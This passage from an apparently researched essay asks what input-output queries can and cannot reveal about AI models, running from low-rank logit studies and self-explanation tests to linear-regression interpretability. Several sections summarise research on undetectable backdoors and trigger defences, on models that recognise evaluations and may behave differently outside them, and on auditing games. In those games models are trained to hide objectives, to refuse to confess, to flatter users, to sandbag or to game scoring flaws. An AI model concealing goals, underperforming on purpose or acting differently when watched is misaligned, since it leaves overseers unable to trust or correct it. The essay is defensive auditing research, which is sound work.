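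For OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536, so the fixed rank could still be enormous. If the pattern held exactly in an infinite matrix, capturing 90% of the total squared size would take a rank of about 40 trillion, compared with about 57,000 if α were 0.6. The rank is low compared with the number of possible prompts, but the result doesn't mean that a few hundred numbers summarise a language model.

The pattern is nevertheless strong enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues took a target prompt and found weights v_h that made its row approximately equal to a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. They then produced a continuation of the target one token at a time:

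1. Attach the text generated so far to each of the other prompts and query the model for the next-token logits.
2. Add up these logits using the weights v_h.
3. Convert the sum to probabilities, draw a token, and repeat.

They did this for 50 targets, generating five continuations of 15 tokens for each. The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context, even when the other prompts were random strings of tokens. Golowich and colleagues warn that someone might use the method to get past a filter that blocks harmful prompts. In these experiments, though, finding the weights required querying the model on the target prompt with various continuations. They expect that a different model could supply the weights, but they left this for later work.

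Golowich, Liu and Shetty prove in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) that an efficient algorithm can learn an approximate copy of any model whose logit matrices are close enough to low rank. Like the Kushilevitz–Mansour method, the algorithm must choose its queries, because even a rank-2 model can encode a problem that experts widely believe is infeasible to learn from random samples. The researchers ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a small story-writing model. The copy had rank 4,000 and wrote recognisable but clumsy English, such as "he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

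However, the theorem doesn't yet cover the measured models. It requires the approximation error to fall as 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is a large constant. For a version of OLMo with a billion parameters, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank.

### A model's account of itself

It is much easier to ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply is another output of f and need not describe how the model produced the first answer, but it often implies something we can test. If the stated reason for declining a loan is a missed payment, deleting the record of it from the file should usually change the recommendation.

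Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested such predictions with multiple-choice questions. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to the end of each question, sometimes pointing to a wrong answer, and chose a wording that changed the answer about half the time. They then asked whether Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, would change its answer if the hint were removed, and what the new answer would be.

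Without special training, Qwen was very poor at predicting how its answer would change if a hint were removed. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It predicted its answer correctly in 96.4% of cases where removing the hint made no difference, but predicted the new answer correctly in only 10.3% of cases where removing the hint changed the answer. Its explanations would have reassured users when the hint had decided the answer.

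Li and colleagues then trained a copy of Qwen on examples of the correct predictions. On new questions, the copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached 58.1%. They found a similar but smaller advantage when the task was to predict the effects of changing Qwen's internal activations. They conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, so training a model to explain itself works better than training a different model to explain it.

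The hint experiment has a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen will tend to answer a question as Qwen does, so it can often predict the answer without the hint by working out its own. Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. The result shows that a copy predicts the original well, but the copy doesn't need any insight into how either model works to do this.

Rezaee and colleagues' biography experiment, on models without special training, had more mixed results. The facts Gemma selected for itself scored higher than those selected by any other black-box method they tried on it, but the facts Llama selected for itself scored lower than those Gemini and Gemma selected for it. On this measure, Rezaee and colleagues' claim that their interpreter beats self-explanation holds only for Llama.

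Whether a model's account of itself is reliable depends on the model, the task and the training, so users need to test it in each case. Li and colleagues recommend checking such accounts against direct experiments when the stakes are high. Checking whether a hint in a prompt affected the answer, for example, takes one more query.

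## What can inputs and outputs not settle, and does access to the inside settle it?

Sometimes one more query is enough to tell two models apart. For example, the lender's model f and the postcode model g agree on every real applicant but differ on an invented one.

Other differences are harder to detect. Two models may differ only on inputs that nobody can find in a reasonable time. They may also give the same output for every input but compute it differently, so no query can distinguish them. Looking inside reveals such differences in some models, but there are proofs that it fails for others.

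### Backdoors that queries can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. For a fee, it could then tell rejected customers how to change the final digits of the loan amount they request so that the model would approve them.

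"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a firm can plant a backdoor in any model in a way that queries won't reveal. Even if an auditor can query both the original model and the backdoored one, finding a single input on which they differ is computationally infeasible without the backdoor's secret key. A real auditor would be worse off, with no clean copy for comparison. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. This assumption is mild, because internet security already depends on such signatures.

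This result is stranger than the earlier warnings about secret passwords, because every applicant's form has a slightly altered version that the model would approve. Yet those altered forms are so rare among all possible forms that a search almost never finds one. The two input-output maps do differ, and a search with unlimited computing time would find where.

This theorem covers only auditors who rely on queries. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that access to the weights doesn't help either for two simple kinds of model: a weighted sum of randomly chosen waves (random Fourier features) and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of random weights. In both cases, the dishonest trainer follows the standard procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. The first proof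 assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the second assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

These results are narrow, since language models don't keep their hidden layers random. But they rule out the general claim that anyone with the weights can find any backdoor. Control over training is more useful than access to the weights, because the bank could supply the random numbers itself. This protects a bank that rents only computing power, but not one that also relies on the firm's expertise. The bank could also disrupt the backdoor by adding noise to every input, if it knows roughly how large the secret alterations are.

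### Catching a trigger when it arrives

It may be easier to judge one suspicious input than to search for a backdoor with no clues. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a function f with outputs 0 and 1 from some class F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
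3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger must be random, because if the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one, and defence would be impossible.

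With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The best defender wins with probability

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). The defender uses random examples to predict the output on the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and compares the vote with the actual output. This strategy needs only inputs and outputs. Since the formula also limits defenders who study the function's description, looking inside can reduce the failure rate by no more than a constant factor.

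Access to the inside can matter much more when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is efficient for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, and for some other classes. For decision trees with uniformly random yes/no inputs, they give a defence that takes only as long as running the tree once.

This is possible because the trigger usually reaches an unusually deep leaf in the backdoored tree. An input that reaches a leaf after d questions shares it with a fraction 1/2ᵈ of all inputs. Suppose the original and backdoored trees each have at most 1,000 leaves and differ on at most one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) inputs. They disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees, so the depths of those two leaves must add up to at least 40. In the original tree, a random trigger reaches a leaf less than 20 questions deep more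 than 99.9% of the time. Its leaf in the backdoored tree must then be more than 20 questions deep. Fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf that deep, so the defender can flag any input that does. The input-output map doesn't determine leaf depth, because two trees can compute the same function with leaves at different depths.

Defence is harder for circuits, which are general programs built from logic gates. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, even when the defender has the circuit's full description. The proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that any two of similar size that compute the same function look alike. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every network either. The proof does not show whether ordinary training produces networks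 that are as hard to read as obfuscated programs.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often write that they are being evaluated, and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Test prompts and real prompts are then different inputs to the input-output map, and the auditor has sampled the wrong ones. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear benign in evaluations and act differently in use.

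The measured difference doesn't always go in that direction. Hsu and Arnesen studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. These results don't exclude deception in other models, but they show that a poor test result can also be misleading.

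### When mechanism matters

Suppose two programs give the same output on every possible input. An applicant has no reason to care which one the lender uses, since the score is the same either way, but the difference matters when somebody changes the program.

If the lender decides that a clean record should add 5 points instead of 4 for people with a steady income, a program that multiplies and adds needs one new number, while a table of all eight answers needs two. Another program might add the postcode flag and later subtract it. If a programmer deletes the subtraction because it seems pointless, everyone in a flagged postcode gains a point. No one could have predicted this from queries made before the edit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* considers guidance about such interventions a key virtue of explaining a system by its mechanism.

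Further training can also separate models with the same map. Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. It computes f(x) = x if a = b = 1, and also if a = 10 and b = 0.1. Now train each version on one new example, in which the output for x = 1 should be 2. We take one step of gradient descent on the squared error, which moves each weight against its gradient, with a step size of 0.01:

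| Starting weights | Output for x = 1 before training | New weights | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | a = 1.02, b = 1.02 | 1.04 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 1 | a = 10.002, b = 0.3 | 3.00 |

After one step, a single query can tell the two models apart. Someone who can train a model further and then query it can therefore learn things about its mechanism that they couldn't learn by querying the original. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* recommends further training as a way to search for harmful capabilities that a model has but doesn't normally display. This is especially relevant if a developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then do the same training.

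Mechanism also matters for claims about how a system works or thinks. If a law forbade the lender to process postcodes, the program that adds and subtracts the flag would break it, even though the flag never affects a score. Similarly, the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981 a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and returns its next line. It would converse as well as the people who wrote the conversations, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. If so, behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, because that depends on how the system produces its answers.

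This is a good argument against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it gives little reason to suspect that an actual language model is a lookup table. Even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens were sensible, the table would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model that fits on a computer must calculate most of its answers. This conclusion relies on one fact about the inside, the amount of storage the model uses, but not on interpreting the weights.

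### More than one explanation of the inside

A network has too little storage to hold a giant table, but many algorithms remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weights settle which one a network uses. They studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers tried both usual approaches.

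One approach is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that can reproduce the outputs on its own, and then work out what its neurons represent. Many different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and several interpretations were consistent with their neurons' activity.

The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its intermediate steps. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, researchers change the neurons' values and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and each matched several sets of neurons.

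The weights determine exactly what arithmetic the network performs, but they don't determine the short description that a person would want, at least by the standards researchers currently use. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it offers few ways to test an explanation. A larger task would provide more tests, but a larger network would contain many more candidate circuits.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* also questions the assumption that each network has one correct division into parts. Biologists can describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. This reply is sensible when the descriptions are at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same purpose and level of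 detail, and these still conflicted. Either algorithm may be good enough for someone who wants to edit the network, if it predicts the effect of the edit, but the conflict is a serious problem for someone who wants to say how the network really computes XOR.

It may be easier to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm than to say what that algorithm is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all more than 96% accurate.

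To compare two networks, the researchers make variants of each by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activations into another's. The score ranges from 0, when a network's own variants are always more similar to it than the other network is, to 1, when its variants are no more similar. Pairs that used the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

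This is good evidence that activations can distinguish broad families of algorithms. The transformers didn't all have the same map, though, since two models that are each 96% accurate can disagree on up to 8% of inputs. The method also requires knowing which components it can safely alter. For ordinary language models, this means finding a circuit first, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that there may be several to choose from.

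### Does trust require looking inside?

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that black-box interaction is enough for people to judge whether to trust a model, so interpretability isn't necessary. On this account, trusting a model means expecting it to fulfil a contract, which specifies a distribution of inputs, some tasks and a standard for success. The contract concerns the model's outputs, which anyone who can run the model at will can measure on any input. Doctors, for instance, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

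Shen also considers black-box interaction necessary, because reading a complicated program cannot replace running it. Software engineers test code they have already read, and some programs behave in ways that nobody can work out by inspection. This argument is persuasive for large models, but Shen concedes that inspection can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple, as with the lender's formula.

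*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* takes nearly the opposite position. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Their tests have not reliably found adversarial inputs, backdoors or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for failures more efficiently and can examine components separately. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

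These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Shen writes about what is possible in principle and admits that judging a model through queries can take enormous effort. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem shows that the effort can exceed what any auditor could manage. The bank in their example could confirm that its model treats ordinary applicants well, which is a contract about a distribution of inputs, but not that nobody can buy an approval, because buyers choose their inputs with help from someone who has the key.

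But in Goldwasser and colleagues' results for random networks, seeing the weights doesn't solve this, although controlling the random numbers used in training does help. The argument for more access may therefore be strongest where it concerns how developers train their models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that some purposes may require more. One reason it gives is that query results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is true for the exact inputs an auditor submits, but it doesn't follow for other inputs, especially when a model can recognise tests and could behave differently outside them.

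### Audits with different kinds of access

Researchers can also compare kinds of access by experiment. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and other people try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier games with human auditors. In the first, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. In the second, also from 2025, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

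Four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributed, and auditors who know the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

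For each behaviour, they trained two versions on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it. They then trained all the versions not to confess, using a weaker method for one of each pair and a stronger method for the other. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was correct. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

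The most successful tools queried the model in three unusual ways. Text completion has the model continue raw text without the usual chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message. Prefilling makes it begin its answer with chosen words. In each case, another language model generated many different prompts and gave all the results to the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that identified the behaviour |
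|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The last row is one of five white-box tools. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features that people can often name. Activation oracles are models that describe activations in words. With the weaker training against confession, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions trained on documents, but made little difference on versions trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. Versions trained on conversations with the stronger training were the hardest,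 and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points for them.

The black-box tools clearly did better than the white-box tools here, but access wasn't the only difference between them. Without generated prompts, the same three kinds of black-box query did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often used them poorly, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion it never tried it. Most of the white-box tools, by contrast, analysed activations from just 50 generic prompts. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write code that only passed specific tests. The sparse autoencoder found a strong clue, features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A better agent, or better preparation of the white-box evidence, might change the ranking.

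The winning tools also need more access than "black-box" suggests. They remove the chat format or choose the first words of an answer, which a customer who can only send chat messages may not be able to do. They query the underlying model, whose input-output map covers many more inputs than the product's. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose behaviours that fairly natural prompts can bring out, and none of these behaviours depended on a secret key, so their results are weak evidence about deliberately hidden backdoors.

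Some versions of the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

Other versions were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. On one of these, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, compared with 8 using the sparse autoencoder, 14 using activation oracles and 15 using prefilling with generated prompts. The sparse autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy. The model's answers to those ordinary questions revealed the bias.

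## Does a sparse linear regression offer more to reason with than its input-output map?

Getting anything useful out of a language model's internals takes special tools. The inside of a sparse linear regression is just a short list of weights that anyone can read. Suppose the lender switches to a model that asks thirty yes/no questions but uses only five of the answers:

f = 1 + 3·x₁ + 2·x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 4·x₅

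Here x₁ is a steady income, x₂ a clean repayment record, x₃ owning a home, x₄ a recent move and x₅ a past bankruptcy. The other 25 weights are zero, and the lender approves scores of 4 or more. Most people would call this model interpretable, but it isn't obvious what the formula offers beyond the input-output map.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue like this:

1. The weights determine every output.
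2. The outputs determine every weight.
3. To read a weight is therefore to state a fact about the input-output map. The 3 in the formula means that a steady income adds 3 points, whatever the other answers are.
4. Anything else that people see in a weight, such as a cause of default, comes from outside the model.
5. So the weights give a person nothing to reason with beyond the map.

Several writers defend parts of this. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, say that the weights fully describe a linear model, and they consider it misleading to call such a model intrinsically interpretable. Conversely, the input-output map determines the weights, because a linear function can be recovered with one more query than it has inputs. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, notes that the weights translate directly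 into how f behaves. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, warns that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism and not nature's. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that a model looks understandable largely because of the names of its variables. But none of them concludes that the weights add nothing, or combines the steps into one argument.

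The equivalence between weights and outputs has one small exception. Suppose a form offers three options (own, rent or other), and the regression has a weight for each. Adding 2 to all three weights and subtracting 2 from the constant leaves every score unchanged, because every applicant picks exactly one option. The weights here contain something the map lacks, but only an arbitrary choice about how to divide the score between the constant and the weights.

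The weights may still add something, because two descriptions can contain the same information and differ in how easily people can use it. For example, 1,001 and 7 · 11 · 13 are the same number, but only the product shows at a glance that 13 divides it. To see whether a regression formula has this kind of advantage, we first have to set aside what people learn from other sources.

### Standard errors

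A published regression usually gives a standard error for each weight, which estimates how much the weight would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new data. The standard error isn't part of the model, because it depends on the data used to fit the model. For example, the line y = x is the best fit for the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and also for the points (0, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 3), but the usual formula gives the slope a standard error of 0 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

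That formula also relies on assumptions about where the data came from, typically that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise of constant variance. Breiman complains that researchers published hundreds, perhaps thousands, of articles based on significant weights without asking whether a linear model could have produced their data. One study regressed the salaries of university staff on gender and 25 other variables and found that the weight on gender was significant at the 5% level, which people accepted as strong evidence of discrimination.

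The assumptions are hard to check. Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and gradually made the true relationship less linear. Standard tests of fit didn't reject the linear model until the relationship was extremely nonlinear.

### A large weight on an unrelated input

Causal readings of weights need assumptions too, and a perfect fit doesn't supply them. Suppose we weigh people in their clothes (x₁) and then weigh the clothes alone (x₂). If z is a person's body weight and n is the weight of the clothes, then

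x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n, y = z

and the regression that predicts body weight exactly is y = x₁ − x₂. The two weights are equally large. Yet if heavier people don't wear heavier clothes, x₂ is independent of y and can't predict it at all on its own.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) takes the general form of this example from work by Haufe and others in 2014. If x₁ = a·z + d₁·n and x₂ = d₂·n, the exact fit is

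y = (1/a)·x₁ − (d₁/(a·d₂))·x₂

so the weight on the unrelated input can be as large as we like. In medicine, x₁ might be a marker for a disease whose normal level differs between men and women. A model that also knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose the disease more accurately. The paper concludes that such examples refute the widespread belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

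The coefficient of −1 on clothes correctly describes the map. If the weight of the clothes (x₂) rises by a kilogram while total weight (x₁) stays the same, the predicted body weight falls by a kilogram. It should fall, because someone with the same total weight and heavier clothes must be lighter. The example refutes one interpretation of the coefficient, which reads −1 as the relationship between clothes and body weight in the population. The conditional average of f given x₂ describes that relationship, and it is flat. The coefficient matches the marginal average, which falls by a kilogram for each kilogram of clothes.

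Brain researchers often correct for this, because their models predict behaviour from many signals that share noise. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses Haufe's transformation, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs and divides by the variance of the target. In the clothes example this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. According to *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, the need for this correction depends on the model's direction. Weights can usually be interpreted as they stand in a forward model, which describes how underlying factors produce the measurements, but usually not in a backward model, which predicts a factor from the measurements.

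This correction supports the sceptic. The covariance matrix times the weights is the covariance of each input with the model's output, so we can calculate it for any black box by running the model on real cases. We can't calculate it from the weights alone, because it also depends on how the inputs vary together.

Calling x₂ unimportant would also be wrong. If z and n have equal variances, x₁ alone can explain at most half the variance in body weight, while x₁ and x₂ together can explain all of it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) acknowledges that its analysis defines importance by each input's own association with the target, and that real suppressors are rarely completely uncorrelated with the target.

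### Many equations for the same data

The choice of inputs can also be nearly arbitrary. Breiman considers finding the best regression on five of 30 variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many usually give errors within 1% of the lowest. In the three such equations he gives as an illustration, only x₈ appears in more than one, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another.

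Breiman calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same events. Each equation's weights correctly describe its own input-output map. But if the data barely favour one equation over another, the favoured equation's weights are poor evidence about which variables matter in the world.

A weight can even change sign when the list of inputs changes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu and vaccination. Suppose the risk of flu is 20% for old people and 10% for young people, and vaccination lowers each by 5 percentage points. If 80% of vaccinated people and 20% of unvaccinated people are old, then 13% of the vaccinated get flu, compared with 12% of the unvaccinated. A regression that includes age gives vaccination a weight of −5 points, and one that leaves age out gives it +1.

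Breiman also describes a case in which a black box was a better guide than the weights. The data had 19 variables for predicting which of 155 hepatitis patients would die. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, had an error rate of 17.4%. Its largest weights, relative to their standard errors, were on variables 7 and 11. But a regression on only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone survives.

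A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, and variables 12 and 17 stood out in permutation importance. When Breiman ran a logistic regression on variable 12 alone, its error rate was 15.7%, lower than with all 19 variables. That gap amounts to fewer than three patients, so it is weak evidence. The failure of variables 7 and 11 is stronger evidence. Breiman concludes that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", which is right for anyone who wants to learn about hepatitis. Someone who wants to know how the logistic regression itself uses variable 7 can still read that from the weight.

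### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

People who call a linear model interpretable may have different properties in mind. Lipton separates three:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** we understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution.

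The lender's formula is easy to simulate because it takes at most five additions and subtractions. A linear model with thousands of nonzero weights is hard to simulate, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be more transparent. Decomposability depends on the inputs, and linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can use raw data whose meaning is plain. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are strictly more interpretable. Linear models seem to have a better record in the study of nature, but Lipton knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

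Algorithmic transparency is the only item on the list that clearly goes beyond the trained model's input-output map, because it concerns the function that training would produce from other data. For a fixed set of input variables, least squares has a unique solution unless one variable is a weighted sum of the others. Sparsity weakens this advantage, because if thousands of five-variable equations fit almost equally well, a small change in the data can change which variables are selected.

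Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, object to decomposability even when every input is familiar. They imagine a rule that diagnoses cancer when

0.3·(tumour size in mm²) + 0.4·(a measure of shape) + 0.5·(% growth) > 10

The weights in the formula depend on the units, so comparing them doesn't show which feature matters more. Size has a weight of 0.3 and growth has a weight of 0.5, but if we measure size in square centimetres instead of square millimetres, its weight becomes 30. Another objection is that a sum of size, shape and growth has no physical meaning, so the formula is only a "quasi-explanation".

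The warning about comparing weights is correct. The objection to adding unlike quantities is too strong, because each weight has its own units and converts square millimetres or percentages into points on a common scale, much as prices let us add the cost of apples and oranges. Huber and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that easy arithmetic is no reason for a doctor to trust the diagnosis.

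### How much of the work do labels do?

Wentworth starts from a causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram's mathematics doesn't depend on these words. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replace the words, the model is the same but looks much less interpretable.

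Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world. Someone can label a node "tree", but checking that it reliably represents trees is as hard as checking this for a neuron.

This is a good argument about models with internal variables, but a linear regression has none. Its labels belong to the inputs, and a neural network with the same inputs has the same labels, so they can't explain why the regression seems easier to understand. If we replaced "steady income" and the other labels in the lender's formula with random strings, we could still work out the highest possible score and which answers lower it. But we could no longer notice an odd weight, such as a negative weight on a steady income.

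Some readers of the post replied that size matters more than Wentworth allows. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the probabilistic model more interpretable, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can understand either model. One reader suggested that the title would have been more defensible if it had said that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

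Other replies concerned how people build the models, but this doesn't favour regression over deep learning. In some systems, engineers can design each part to do a job they understand, then reason about how the parts fit together. Deep learning instead adjusts all the parts at once to improve the final output. Least squares also fits all the weights together, which is why the weight on clothes made sense only alongside the weight on the total.

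A further reply was that a probabilistic model reaches its answers by a known inference procedure, which limits what it can be doing. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running such a procedure on a large set of unlabelled variables, they would have learned a lot about the network before identifying any of the variables. This reply does apply to regression, because knowing that a model computes a weighted sum of five inputs rules out almost every possible function, even if the inputs are unlabelled.

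### Facts about every input at once

The lender's formula lets us derive facts about all applicants without running the model on any of them:

- The highest possible score is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the lowest is 1 − 1 − 4 = −4.
- A steady income never lowers anyone's score.
- One wrong answer on the form can't change the score by more than 4 points.
- The lender never approves anyone with a past bankruptcy, because the highest score such a person can get is 3.

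The fact about bankruptcy covers 2²⁹ possible forms, or about 537 million. An auditor who assumed nothing about the model would have to submit all of them to establish that fact from queries. An auditor who already knew that the model was linear would need only 31 queries, and would then have the formula. The advantage therefore comes from knowing that the model is linear. Linearity is also a property of the map, but a modest number of queries can't establish it.

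The formula is useful whether or not we can see inside the model. Suppose someone proved that a neural network with millions of weights computed exactly the same scores. The formula would be just as useful for reasoning about the network's decisions, even though the network didn't use it to calculate the scores.

Because the model is linear, a computer could find the maximum score even with a thousand nonzero weights, by answering "yes" wherever the weight is positive. Sparsity makes the calculation short enough for a person to do. But a short program can also compute a function that nobody can reason about in this way, such as the SHA-256 hash, so brevity alone isn't enough.

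Räz gives the most careful account of why form matters. He deliberately leaves aside a model's inner workings and asks what it takes to understand f itself, so he accepts much of the sceptic's starting point. He lists four helpful properties of linear models:

- Their graph is a flat surface.
- Each weight directly describes how the output responds to one input.
- The contributions of the inputs add up without interactions.
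- The same change in an input has the same effect everywhere.

The constant effect allows what he calls local-to-global inference. Someone who learns how a linear model behaves around one applicant knows how it behaves around all of them.

Decision trees don't allow this, because knowing a tree's output in one region of inputs doesn't help predict its output in the others. People understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide up the cases. A small tree can contain interactions among many inputs and still be easy to follow. Räz therefore doubts that interpretability can be measured on a single scale. Interpretability tends to fall with more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves and more interactions, but a model can be simple in some of these respects and complex in others.

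Generalised additive models keep part of the advantage of linear ones. They have the form

f = a + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each fᵢ can be a curve. The effect of raising an input from one value to another is still the same for everyone, whatever their other inputs, so a separate plot for each input describes the whole function. But the effect of one more year of age, say, may now depend on the person's age.

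### The practical case for simple models

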